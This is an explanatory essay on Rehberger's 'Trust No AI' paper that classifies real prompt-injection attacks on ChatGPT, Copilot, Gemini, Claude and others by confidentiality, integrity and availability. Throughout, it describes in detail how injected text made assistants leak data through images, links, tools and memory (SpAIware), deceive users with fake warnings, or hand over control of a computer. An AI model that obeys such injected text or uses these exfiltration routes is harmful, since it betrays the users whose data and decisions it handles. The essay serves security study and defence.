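# Johann Rehberger's "Trust No AI": prompt injection and the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems

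## The paper, prompt injection and the three security properties

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model (LLM), a model that generates text from a prompt. An attacker places text in the prompt to override or change what the developer or user asked for. Chatbots, email assistants and coding tools build their prompts partly from material that strangers wrote, so the attack can reach someone who only asked for a summary of a web page.

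*Trust No AI* is a paper of roughly 2,500 words on these attacks by Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher who runs the blog Embrace The Red. He released it on 8 December 2024, building on research presented at the security conferences Black Hat Europe and Microsoft's BlueHat. The paper sorts attacks on products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and other companies by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Security specialists call these properties the CIA triad, after their initials. Rehberger says he hopes to help bridge a gap between academic and industry security research.

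The paper compiles disclosures. It reports no success rates, does not choose its products by a rule, and does not test one defence against another. About thirty of its 49 references are to Rehberger's own posts, talks and demonstrations. This kind of record can show that an attack worked at least once against a named product, and often what the vendor changed afterwards. Readers cannot tell from it how often the attack would have succeeded, or whether the products left out were safer or had merely drawn less attention.

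### How outside text becomes an instruction

An LLM application usually adds other text to the user's request before sending it to the model. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, come first, followed by the user's request and any material it calls for, such as an email, a web page or a search result. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes and generates. Rehberger describes the core of the problem as the commingling of trusted and untrusted data in that final prompt.

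Suppose a person asks an email assistant to summarise a message about a team lunch. The system prompt calls for a short, plain summary, but the sender has added a line at the bottom of the message asking that any summary be in rhyme. A human secretary would recognise that line as part of the message, not an order from the boss. The model can judge only by the text's wording and position. If the assistant returns a rhyming summary, the sender has changed the behaviour of somebody else's software. The rhyme is harmless, but a sender could request the contents of the inbox in the same way.

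Developers do try to mark which text carries authority. *SoK*, a survey of prompt-injection research by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), summarises the rankings in several vendors' documents, which place the developer's instructions above the user's message and give no authority to retrieved documents, web pages or tool outputs. Vendors train models to respect this order, and the models tend to follow it, but nothing in them enforces it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He writes that an LLM only ever predicts the next token, so labels and training are attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying mechanism lacks.

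Damianakis and Psounis separate direct from indirect prompt injection by where the attacker's text enters the model's input. They write the input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the set of outside data segments. An injection is direct if the attacker puts text into u and indirect if the text goes into a segment of d, as it did with the lunch email. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses the attacker's identity instead. In a direct injection the attacker is the system's primary user, while in an indirect one the attacker is a third party and the primary user is often the victim. Nearly all of Rehberger's cases are indirect. The main exception is a user who coaxes a chatbot into revealing its system prompt.

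People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. A jailbreak targets the model's safety training to obtain content that the developer trained the model to refuse. It can work on a model with no system prompt, whereas prompt injection needs an instruction from someone other than the attacker to override.

### From a private report to a name

Rehberger credits the discovery of prompt injection to the company Preamble, which reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022 as a "command injection" vulnerability. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the first email to 3 May. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, and Preamble published its account on 22 September.

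On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which a sentence inside a text meant for translation made OpenAI's GPT-3 print a taunt instead of translating. GPT-3 still printed the taunt when Goodside used a longer instruction that warned it about such tricks. A day later the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He later noted in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025) that he had coined the term but not found the vulnerability. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), from the security firm NCC Group, names Jon Cefalu as the person who reported the flaw in May and Goodside as the one who made it public in September.

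Goodside's examples were direct injections, and an attacker who can only disrupt their own session has limited reach. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could steer an application for a different user by placing text where the application would later retrieve it. They called this attack indirect prompt injection and likened processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. The text could be on a web page, arrive by email, or be pasted in by a user who had copied it from the attacker's site.

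### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written web application builds its query by joining a fixed piece of SQL to whatever a visitor typed into a form, such as a username. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change what the query does, and may be able to read or delete the whole database. Both this attack and the lunch email work because a program joins trusted instructions to untrusted input and sends the result as a single string.

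Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The developer writes the SQL with a placeholder for the username and passes the username separately. The database then treats the username as a value, never as a command, whatever characters it contains. David C notes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, because better defaults and methods spread after a decade of breaches.

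Willison at first hoped for something similar, an interface that would accept instructions and data as separate parameters. One GPT-3 model already had "instruction" and "input" fields, but text in the input field could still override the instructions. Separate fields do not help if their contents end up in the same stream of tokens. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* to knowing how to beat SQL injection but not how to beat prompt injection reliably. In April 2023, Willison added a note to the original post calling parameterised prompts extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current LLM designs.

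Rehberger agrees that prompt injection "currently does not have a deterministic fix". A deterministic fix works on every input because of how the system is built, as a parameterised query does against SQL injection. A filter that catches most attacks is weaker, since an attacker can keep rewording the text until one version gets through. Rehberger's claim doesn't rule out defences that lower the odds of an attack or limit its damage, and the paper recommends many of these. But developers don't have guidance as precise as they have for SQL injection. David C, who thanks Rehberger for discussions on the subject, goes further and calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because engineers who trained on that problem may expect an equally good fix.

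### The triad and the paper's sixteen scenarios

If developers cannot reliably keep hostile instructions out, they need to know what those instructions can damage. Rehberger uses the triad to classify this damage. He defines confidentiality as "the fact of private information being kept secret" (Cambridge dictionary), integrity as "guarding against improper information modification" (a NIST guide on protecting data), and availability as being "present or ready for immediate use" (Merriam-Webster). He acknowledges that some specialists find the triad incomplete, but defends it as the agreed minimum for data security.

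The lunch email can illustrate all three properties. An added line would break confidentiality if it made the assistant send the user's other messages to the sender, integrity if it made the assistant report the wrong restaurant, and availability if it made the assistant refuse to summarise the email.

Rehberger describes eight scenarios under confidentiality, five under integrity and three under availability. The confidentiality scenarios mostly involve ways private data can leave an application, such as through images, links and tools that the model can call. The integrity scenarios include scams, hidden characters and messages that change depending on who reads them, while the availability scenarios involve loops and refusals. Rehberger remarks that availability comes up less often in discussions of prompt injection, which fits the uneven counts. The counts also reflect what one researcher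 looked for, so they don't show how common each harm is.

"Trust No AI" ends each group of attacks with a list of mitigations. The confidentiality list includes keeping secrets out of the system prompt and refusing to load images from unknown sites. The integrity list centres on treating the model's output as untrusted, and the availability list on limiting running time and the number of requests. All three lists include some form of human involvement before the software acts, and output encoding, which converts text so that the program receiving it displays it instead of executing it. The triad groups attacks by the damage they do, but fixing one weak point may prevent several kinds of damage.

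### Earlier ways of sorting the same attacks

Greshake and colleagues classified prompt injection by its consequences before Rehberger did. They listed six threats: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and availability. They sorted by threat rather than technique so that the list would stay useful as models and methods changed. Only availability shares its name with a property in the triad, though information gathering is plainly a loss of confidentiality.

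Rehberger cites the January 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), which divides the effects of indirect prompt injection into availability violations, integrity violations, privacy compromises and abuse violations. Abuse means that an attacker repurposes a system for their own ends, and it includes phishing and spreading malware. The integrity and abuse categories overlap, since false summaries of documents appear under both. Rehberger credits NIST with highlighting privacy, integrity and availability, but leaves out abuse.

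In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues replaced abuse with "misuse enablement", in which an attacker gets around restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. They now name "at least three" goals for indirect injection: availability, integrity and privacy. They define an integrity violation as forcing a system to perform against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker. Fraudulent recommendations easily fit this definition, but they fit less well under the one Rehberger quotes, which concerns improper changes to information.

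The table shows where each scheme places the same five effects.

| Effect of the injected text | Greshake and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues, 2024 | Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 | Rehberger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data reaches an attacker | Information gathering | Privacy | Privacy | Confidentiality |
| The user receives a scam or phishing link | Fraud | Abuse | Integrity | Integrity |
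| The user receives altered information | Manipulated content | Integrity and abuse | Integrity | Integrity |
| The user ends up with malware | Malware | Abuse | Integrity | Confidentiality |
| The assistant stops giving useful answers | Availability | Availability | Availability | Availability |

The categories were largely in place before December 2024, and the paper's contribution is the evidence it adds to them. Most of the techniques that NIST's 2024 edition lists for indirect injection rest on demonstrations by Greshake and colleagues, who had to present some of their threats as possibilities. They suggested that an assistant with access to email might follow instructions in a message and give away personal data, and that an injection might persist by copying itself into an application's memory. Rehberger could point to both in products on the market, Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT,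 and could report that Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw in July 2024. A company's security team would find it harder to dismiss a dated flaw in software its own staff use than a threat on a list.

Other researchers have since used the same framework, including a group in Australia that published *A CIA Triad-Based Taxonomy of Prompt Attacks on Large Language Models* in the journal *Future Internet* in 2025, but it has not become a standard. Damianakis and Psounis count more than a dozen taxonomies of prompt injection and jailbreaking, built on incompatible principles, of which impact on the triad is just one. They prefer to classify an injection by how its text is constructed rather than by the attacker's goal, because the same construction can serve any goal. Their approach suits people who build tests and want to cover many kinds of attack, while Rehberger's suits someone who runs a product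 and needs to know what harm a successful attack would do.

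## Confidentiality: how private data leaves an AI system

An attacker who has placed instructions in a prompt can make the model read private data, but still needs a way to get the data out of the system (data exfiltration). The eight confidentiality scenarios in *Trust No AI* differ mainly in the route the data takes, and each route needs its own fix.

### Secrets in the system prompt

In one scenario, the attacker is the person using the chatbot and needs no hidden route to get data out. Developers sometimes put sensitive material in the system prompt and assume that users can't see it. Rehberger notes that the system prompt is within the same trust boundary as the user's own text, so a user can often get the model to repeat it. Users did this to Microsoft's Bing Chat. The security company Lakera also built a game, Gandalf, in which players try to extract secrets from a model.

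The paper reports no vendor fix, and leaving secrets out of the system prompt protects them better than teaching a model to withhold it. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Embrace The Red's write-up of a 2026 talk, describes how Microsoft Copilot once revealed its system prompt when Rehberger asked for it in German. Microsoft later blocked that request. Copilot also refused to list its tools, but Rehberger got their names by asking for them in a different file format.

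### Images that load by themselves

Chatbots usually write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, which the application turns into a formatted page. If an answer contains an image, the user's browser requests it from the server named in the image's address, without the user clicking anything. A web address can carry extra text after the server's name, and the server's owner can read that text in the logs. An injection can therefore make the model write an image address that points to the attacker's server and includes private data, such as a summary of the conversation. The browser sends the summary to that server when it tries to load the image.

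Rehberger calls this one of the most common security flaws in LLM applications and lists eleven products that had it: Microsoft's Bing Chat, Azure AI and GitHub Copilot Chat; Google's Bard, Vertex AI, NotebookLM, AI Studio and Colab; OpenAI's ChatGPT; Anthropic's Claude; and Discord.

Microsoft was the first vendor to act. On 8 April 2023, Rehberger reported that an attacker could use a comment or advertisement on a web page to make Bing Chat leak other data from the same page. Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had a fix in place. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, at least part of the fix was a Content Security Policy, which tells the browser which servers a website may load content from. Bing Chat's policy allowed images from only four Microsoft addresses. Willison noted in June 2024 that GitHub had made a similar change to Copilot Chat by disabling images from untrusted sites.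 Such a policy works only if its list of allowed servers is restrictive enough. Google's Bard already had a policy, but Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes a way around it.

OpenAI was slower to act. Rehberger reported the flaw in ChatGPT on 9 April 2023, and the company's first decision was "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. In December 2023 OpenAI introduced a check called url_safe. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT's web application sends the image's address to an OpenAI server, which reports whether the address is safe. If it is unsafe, the application never contacts the outside server hosting the image.

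Rehberger welcomed the check but found gaps within hours. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes a test with 36 addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit. Nine loaded, enough to leak a very short word one character at a time. OpenAI had not published the rules, so he couldn't tell why some addresses passed and others failed. He was more worried that the check ran only when a ChatGPT application requested it, and the iPhone application didn't. A year later, *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), from the security company Tenable, reported another way past the check that still worked at the time of publication.

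### Links, with and without a click

Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams fetch a page when someone posts a link to it, to show its title and a preview. If a chatbot in the channel posts a link with private data in the address, the preview request immediately delivers the data to the linked site. The paper names no vendor that fixed this. Developers can protect their own users by switching off previews for the messages their application posts to Slack, as Willison (2024) noted. Many evidently don't. In 2026, the security firm PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an AI agent people can use through chat apps, was exposed by default on Telegram.

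Without a preview, the attacker has to persuade the user to click a link. Amazon prevented this in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying any links, a fix that Willison recorded in January 2024.

The paper's most elaborate attack of this kind targets Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Office programs. The victim receives an email or shared document containing the attacker's instructions and asks Copilot about it. Copilot then searches for other emails without asking the victim, and writes the contents of one into the address of a harmless-looking link, using characters that the screen does not display. If the victim clicks the link, the contents are sent to the attacker. In his demonstrations, Rehberger obtained sales figures and Slack login codes.

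The timeline in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* shows how easily a vendor can misjudge one part of such an attack. On 17 January 2024 Rehberger reported only the invisible characters, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. On 10 February he sent Microsoft a demonstration of the whole attack, and it opened a case three days later. By 2 July the attack had stopped working. Copilot no longer seemed to display links, but Microsoft didn't answer when he asked how it had fixed the flaw.

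### Tools that send data or change permissions

A model that can invoke tools can send data out through them, without a browser. ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, let it use other companies' services, and one from the automation company Zapier could work with a user's email. Rehberger showed that instructions on a web page could make ChatGPT use this plugin to steal an email. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* calls the technique cross-plugin request forgery, in which text that arrives through one tool triggers another with the user's authority. After Rehberger's 2023 report, Zapier's plugin began asking the user to confirm before it sent an email.

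A second plugin, Chat with Code, could expose private data without sending it to the attacker. The plugin could change settings on GitHub, where programmers store code, so a web page could make ChatGPT turn a user's private repositories public. OpenAI removed the plugin in 2023 and later ended plugins. Their replacement lets developers mark an action as consequential, which forces ChatGPT to ask the user before taking it. Rehberger notes that the replacement faces the same challenge, and the safeguard depends on each developer marking such actions.

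### ChatGPT's memory and SpAIware

The attacks so far end with the conversation, but ChatGPT's memory feature made it possible for an attack to continue indefinitely. It stores facts about the user and adds them to the prompt in later conversations. Rehberger writes that OpenAI introduced the feature in May 2024, but OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a limited test on 13 February. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces "Memory" feature for ChatGPT Plus users* (2024) reports that Plus subscribers, except in Europe and Korea, had it by 29 April, and free users had it by 5 September. Rehberger's own report that outsiders could write to the memory dates from May.

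That report concerned only memory. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, Rehberger showed that a linked Google document, an uploaded image and a web page could each make ChatGPT store false memories. The web page worked less reliably, apparently because OpenAI had added some protection to browsing. A document could also make ChatGPT delete all its stored memories. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability.

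In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration that joined memory to the image route. He named it SpAIware, and it worked as follows:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to read a web page or document that contains the attacker's instructions.
2. ChatGPT invokes its memory tool and stores an instruction to send the user's messages to the attacker's server.
3. In every later conversation, the application places that memory in the prompt.
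4. ChatGPT adds an image to its answers, with the latest messages in the image's address.
5. The application requests the image, which can be invisible, and the attacker's server receives the messages.

The url_safe check had existed for six months and should have blocked the last step. But OpenAI had released its macOS application in 2024 without it, as Rehberger had warned might happen with new applications. OpenAI fixed this in version 1.2024.247 in September 2024, and Rehberger disclosed the attack on 20 September, seventeen months after he first reported the image route.

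The September fix blocked step 5 but not step 2. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* says that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store memories chosen by its author. Software can apply a rule to an address just before requesting it. Memories are harder to control because the model itself triggers their storage, and a request in a document looks much like one from the user. OpenAI could have stopped ChatGPT from invoking the memory tool once a conversation contained outside text, as Rehberger recommended, but users would have lost some legitimate uses. OpenAI instead relied on a "Memory updated" notice that users could inspect.

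A planted memory could still distort or block ChatGPT's answers, and it could leak data again if an attacker found another way to send it out. Rehberger found one within three months. At Black Hat Europe in December 2024, he got past url_safe and used a planted memory to make ChatGPT keep fetching new instructions from his server.

### Control of the whole computer

The eighth scenario concerns Claude Computer Use, which lets Claude operate a computer. Anthropic released a test version in October 2024. Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* describes how text on a web page led Claude to download and run a program that connected to Rehberger's server. He could then send the computer commands remotely.

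An attacker in this position can read any file that Claude's account can open, and no longer needs the model to do it. Anthropic had warned of such attacks in its documentation, and the paper reports no fix. The demonstration ran on a machine set up for the test, so the consequences of a real attack would depend on what else was on the user's computer.

### What the paper's recommendations close

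The paper lists eight recommendations for protecting confidentiality. One, commissioning security reviews and penetration tests, helps a company find these routes but doesn't close any. The table matches the other seven to the routes and gives the main gap in each.

| Recommendation | Route it closes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep sensitive data out of the system prompt | Users reading the system prompt | Private data that enters the prompt later |
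| Do not display links or images to untrusted sites | Images and clickable links | Trusted sites that forward or record data |
| Set a Content Security Policy | Images on web pages | Links the user clicks, and lists that are too broad |
| Do not preview links automatically | Link previews | A user who clicks the link |
| Do not invoke sensitive tools automatically, including those that retrieve data | Tools, and Copilot's search for other emails | Tools the developer wrongly considers harmless |
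| Show the user the action and the data involved beforehand | Tools | Users who approve without reading |
| Encode output for the program that receives it | Hostile code that runs in the user's browser | Ordinary-looking addresses that carry data |

Later incidents have exposed several of these gaps. Salesforce's policy for its AI agents still listed an expired web domain. Security researchers registered the domain and received customer data there, as Willison reported in September 2025. The email program Superhuman allowed images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms, and a form will record any data sent in a request. Willison credits the company with treating this as urgent and fixing it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that frequent alerts can train people to click through them without thinking, which would weaken user confirmation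 as a safeguard.

The list includes little that would help against an attack like the one on Claude Computer Use, beyond asking the user before each risky step. It leaves out isolating the computer and restricting its connections. Rehberger was recommending both by August 2026, when Willison described Rehberger's attack on the coding tool Claude Code.

Most of these measures deal with how data leaves the system because vendors can control that best. Willison calls a system a "lethal trifecta" if it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An email assistant needs private data and untrusted content to be useful, and Embrace The Red argues that external communication is the only part a vendor can realistically enforce limits on.

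### The same routes in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a program for writing software with AI agents, built on code licensed from a smaller company, Windsurf. Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf that May and published some of them in August, in a series called the Month of AI Bugs. Within about a week of Antigravity's release, he found that it had inherited the flaws. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes two familiar ways for data to leave the system. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read a developer's stored passwords and keys, then send them out in an image address or through a web-reading tool that ran without user confirmation.

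According to Willison, when another researcher reported the image route, Google first replied that this was intended behaviour. It then published a list of known issues, which included data exfiltration, and said it was working on fixes. Yet Google says its Gemini assistant doesn't display external images at all, so the company had the remedy and released a new product without it. *The Space Race* (Magid and Kupchik, 2026), by two researchers at Lumia Security, reports that Google had patched three other flaws by February 2026. Two more remained because Google did not think they crossed a security boundary.

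ChatGPT had better defences by then, but they still had gaps. *ZombieAgent*, by the network security company Radware, describes an attack through connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail and GitHub. An email could make ChatGPT send private data to an attacker when the user asked for help with their inbox. The data was sent from OpenAI's servers instead of the user's browser, so the user had no chance to stop it.

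OpenAI had already barred ChatGPT from adding anything to a URL it was given. Radware's attack got around this by supplying a list of complete URLs, each standing for one character, which ChatGPT opened in the order that spelled out the data. Rehberger had demonstrated this weakness on a small scale in December 2023. OpenAI had also tried to keep connectors and memory apart, but the separation worked in only one direction, so a shared file could still plant a lasting instruction to leak data. Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them less than twelve weeks later, on 16 December. This was a clear improvement on 2023, when OpenAI took eight months to produce a partial fix.

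In January 2026 OpenAI described a stricter version of its address check. ChatGPT now loads an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address in public. For any other address, ChatGPT tries a different site or warns the user. An address that the model has built from someone's private data won't be in the crawler's index. This rule is much better than a list of trusted sites, since a trusted site may forward visitors elsewhere.

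Rehberger agrees that it is a significant but incomplete improvement. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he observes that an attacker could still leak data by using a different public page to stand for each character, and that a fairly large blog probably already has enough pages. Such leaks would be slow and small, though a login code is only a few characters long. He also doubts that every team at OpenAI will remember to apply the check. The macOS application lacked it because of such an oversight.

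In October 2025 Rehberger reported that a new preview feature in Microsoft 365 Copilot blocked outside images but would load fonts from outside servers, which leaks data in the same way. He then combined this flaw with Copilot's new memory, producing an attack much like SpAIware. Unlike OpenAI in 2024, Microsoft addressed both parts of the attack. It reported fixing the memory flaw in December 2025 and the font flaw on 5 March 2026. On his blog, Embrace The Red, Rehberger suspects that the memory fix consists of extra training and filtering, which would make an attack harder without ruling it out.

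Anthropic had designed Claude's web-fetching tool to guard against this kind of theft. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described how the researcher Ayush Paul used those links to get Claude to reveal the user's name, home city and employer, by leading it through a site one letter at a time. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and it stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

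## Integrity and availability, and where the categories overlap

Most fixes for data theft block the ways data can leave the system. An attacker who wants an assistant to mislead its user or stop helping doesn't need to get data out, because the misleading or missing answer is itself the harm. *Trust No AI* classifies most misleading answers as integrity problems and missing ones as availability problems.

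### Answers that mislead the reader

Google added AI writing features to Google Docs in 2023. Rehberger tested them by hiding instructions in a document, so that a user who asked for a summary received a fake malware warning and a phone number to call for help. He reported this on 22 June 2023. Google answered "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", according to Embrace The Red's *Google Docs AI Features*. The problem was still unresolved when the paper appeared eighteen months later. In July 2025, TechSpot reported that researchers had put nearly the same warning into Gemini's summaries of Gmail messages.

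In a second attack, injected text made Gemini in Google Drive display a link that took the victim straight into a video call with the scammer. On a call, a scammer can respond to the victim's doubts, which isn't possible with a fixed message.

These scams are more convincing because of where they appear. Permiso, a security company that got false security alerts into Copilot's email summaries, points out that people have learned to distrust emails but not the summary panel beside them.

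An attacker can also choose whom to deceive. Microsoft 365 Copilot has access to the user's name, job title and manager, so one email can carry different instructions for different readers. Embrace The Red's *Who Am I?* describes a test in which Rehberger and two friends each received the same biography of Albert Einstein and asked Copilot about it. Copilot greeted Rehberger under a false identity, told the second reader that access was denied, and gave the third a summary that replaced Einstein's university in Zurich with the University of Washington. An email like this could look harmless to the security staff who check it and deceive only the chief executive. Microsoft replied that the issue did not require immediate servicing.

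### Output that a program acts on

The other two integrity scenarios involve characters that people don't normally see. Unicode, the standard character set for computers, includes "tag" characters that mirror ordinary letters but usually don't appear on screen. Models can read and write them, so an attacker can hide instructions in innocent text or hide data in a model's answer. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* warns that this undermines user confirmation, since a person may approve or forward a message without seeing all of it. Applications can remedy this by removing tag characters from both the prompt and the answer, but that may not be enough. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* explains that injected text can teach a model to decode other invisible characters.

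The last scenario concerns the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Terminals obey certain control codes instead of displaying them, and the researcher Leon Derczynski found that LLMs can produce these codes. Rehberger then wrote a small program that summarised files and web pages in a terminal. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* describes how a hostile page made it clear the screen, move the cursor and beep. Other tests did more serious damage:

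- Codes placed text on the user's clipboard, and in some terminals pasting it could run a command.
- Codes created a clickable link that contained data from the prompt.
- On a Mac, codes made the terminal look up a web address, which could leak data without a click.

Developers can prevent all of this by printing each control code as visible symbols, but some had not done so. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Code did not filter control codes from the descriptions and results of outside tools.

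Rehberger's best example of why output encoding matters is an attack on the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. He asked it to list some standard test strings for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in someone else's browser. The chatbot's own web page ran one of them. He then put instructions in a text file for a user to upload. The model followed them and wrote code in its answer, which the browser ran. The code could read the token that proved the user had logged in, and anyone with that token could take over the account. The demonstration only displayed the token, but the code could easily have been changed to send it elsewhere. Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* reports that the company fixed the flaw a day after he contacted it.

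The DeepSeek flaw was more dangerous than the Google Docs one but much easier to fix. Browsers have exact rules for separating text to display from code to run, so a developer can make sure that model output is always treated as text. The Google Docs flaw involved false statements, and no such rules exist for separating those from true ones.

The paper's integrity mitigations reflect this difference. Rehberger recommends that developers use output encoding, filtering and human involvement. For readers, he notes that vendors have settled on a notice that AI makes mistakes, and suggests that applications cite sources and mark verbatim quotations. A citation would have helped the third reader check where Einstein worked, but it would do little for someone summarising a document that the scammer wrote.

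### Invented facts and bias

Rehberger also counts bias and hallucinations (facts that models invent) as integrity problems. This makes sense from the user's perspective, because a false statement can do the same damage whether it came from an attacker or a model's error, and checking it against a reliable source helps in both cases.

But the integrity category then covers problems with little else in common. The definition Rehberger quotes concerns improper changes to information, and a model that invents a court case hasn't changed any. Bias may show only in a pattern across many answers. A developer can estimate how often a model hallucinates by testing it on ordinary questions, but this reveals little about attacks, since an attacker looks for the unusual input that works.

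The people who must respond also need to know the cause. Guidance for judges in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), treats invented case law as negligence and hidden prompts as deliberate fraud. Judges can punish both as bad-faith litigation, but the guidance adds a further fine and a report to prosecutors for hidden prompts.

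The shared warning label may also fail to alert users to an attack. Copilot's label says that its content may be incorrect, but Rehberger suspects on his blog, Embrace The Red, that most users don't realise this could mean an attacker controls the answer. Someone who expects an occasional wrong date may not suspect that the sender of an email also wrote its summary.

### Loops and refusals

The first availability scenario is a loop. Injected text makes the model call a tool, and the tool's result contains an instruction to call it again. When Rehberger tried this, ChatGPT stopped after about ten calls. According to Embrace The Red's *LLM Apps*, the loop was a minor threat in ChatGPT because the user could stop it and OpenAI would pay for the computing. A loop could be expensive for a company whose software processes incoming messages automatically, with nobody watching.

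In the second scenario, the assistant refused to help one recipient of the Einstein email. Rehberger showed something similar with Apple's email summaries. The user can still open the email, so they lose the assistant's help but not the information.

In the third, a web page or document plants a false memory in ChatGPT, which then answers every question by saying it is under maintenance. According to Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, this continues in new conversations until the user deletes the memory or turns off the memory feature. The fake message makes recovery harder because someone who believes it will wait.

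The mitigations for availability work best against the loop. Rehberger recommends limits on running time, output length and the number of requests, along with checks for repeated tool calls and restricted access to the model. None of these would have stopped the refusal to summarise an email, because a refusal is short and takes little compute. Asking the user before saving a memory could prevent the false maintenance message, since the paper's advice against automatic tool calls covers the memory tool.

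Defending integrity can make a system refuse to answer. Google says that Gemini may decline to answer when it finds malicious content in an email or document. This protects the user from a false summary, but a sender who only wants to prevent a summary could deliberately include suspicious text. Gemini sometimes leaves out the malicious content and answers from the remaining text, which avoids the problem when it works.

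### What the three categories sort

The Einstein email caused losses of both integrity and availability. Several of the paper's other cases are just as hard to assign to one category.

| Case | What the attack changes | What the attacker can achieve | Heading in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpAIware | ChatGPT's memory | Theft of later messages | Confidentiality |
| False maintenance message | ChatGPT's memory | Loss of the assistant | Availability |
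| ZombAIs | The programs on a computer | Control of the computer | Confidentiality |
| Invisible characters | What the user can see | Hidden instructions or hidden data | Confidentiality and integrity |
| Terminal codes | How the terminal behaves | Data theft, deception or disruption | Integrity |
| DeepSeek | The code running in a browser | Control of an account | Integrity |

SpAIware and the false maintenance message exploit the same weakness in ChatGPT, which can save memories from outside text. "Trust No AI" puts them in different categories because SpAIware steals data and the false message blocks answers. A team that organised its repairs by category could stop the data theft but still let outside text add memories, much as OpenAI did in September 2024.

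In ZombAIs, the attacker gains control of a computer and can read, change or delete its files, so any single heading understates the damage. The DeepSeek attack gave the attacker similar control over an account, yet it appears under integrity.

The headings are inconsistent because they mix effects ("Refusal"), methods ("ASCII Smuggling") and attackers' aims ("Scams and Phishing"). Knowing the effect helps defenders judge how urgent an incident is and what needs repair. After a theft, users may have to change their passwords, while after a false summary they need to know which decisions relied on it. Knowing the method helps defenders find which part of the software to change. Knowing the aim helps investigators guess what the attacker will try next, and the aim also matters in court.

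The entry on terminal codes in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses describes the weakness, lists integrity as the property affected, and uses a separate field for consequences, such as running unauthorised commands. Rehberger's cases would fit this format well, with each entry listing every property the attack can harm.

The overlaps don't weaken the paper's main claim that prompt injection can damage all three properties. But they make the triad more useful for checking how each attack affects all three than for assigning it to a single category.

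### Sorting attacks by how they are built

PIAtlas, the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, has six classes, each based on a feature of the text that a model takes into account before it acts: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily an inspector could read it, the reason given for complying, the situation or role described, and the required form of response. The taxonomy leaves out both the attacker's goal and how the text arrives.

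The sender of the lunch email could request a rhyming summary by imitating a message from the developer, claiming that a child's birthday depends on it, or asking the assistant to play a poet. The effect on the user would be the same, but a defence trained against one version might miss the others.

Damianakis and Psounis also merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions and labelled thousands of them. Widely used tests for AI agents covered only some of the techniques. Attackers in a public competition, who could adapt to the defences, favoured methods that those tests underrepresent. A vendor could therefore do well on a standard test and remain exposed to the methods attackers prefer, and sorting attacks by the triad wouldn't reveal this.

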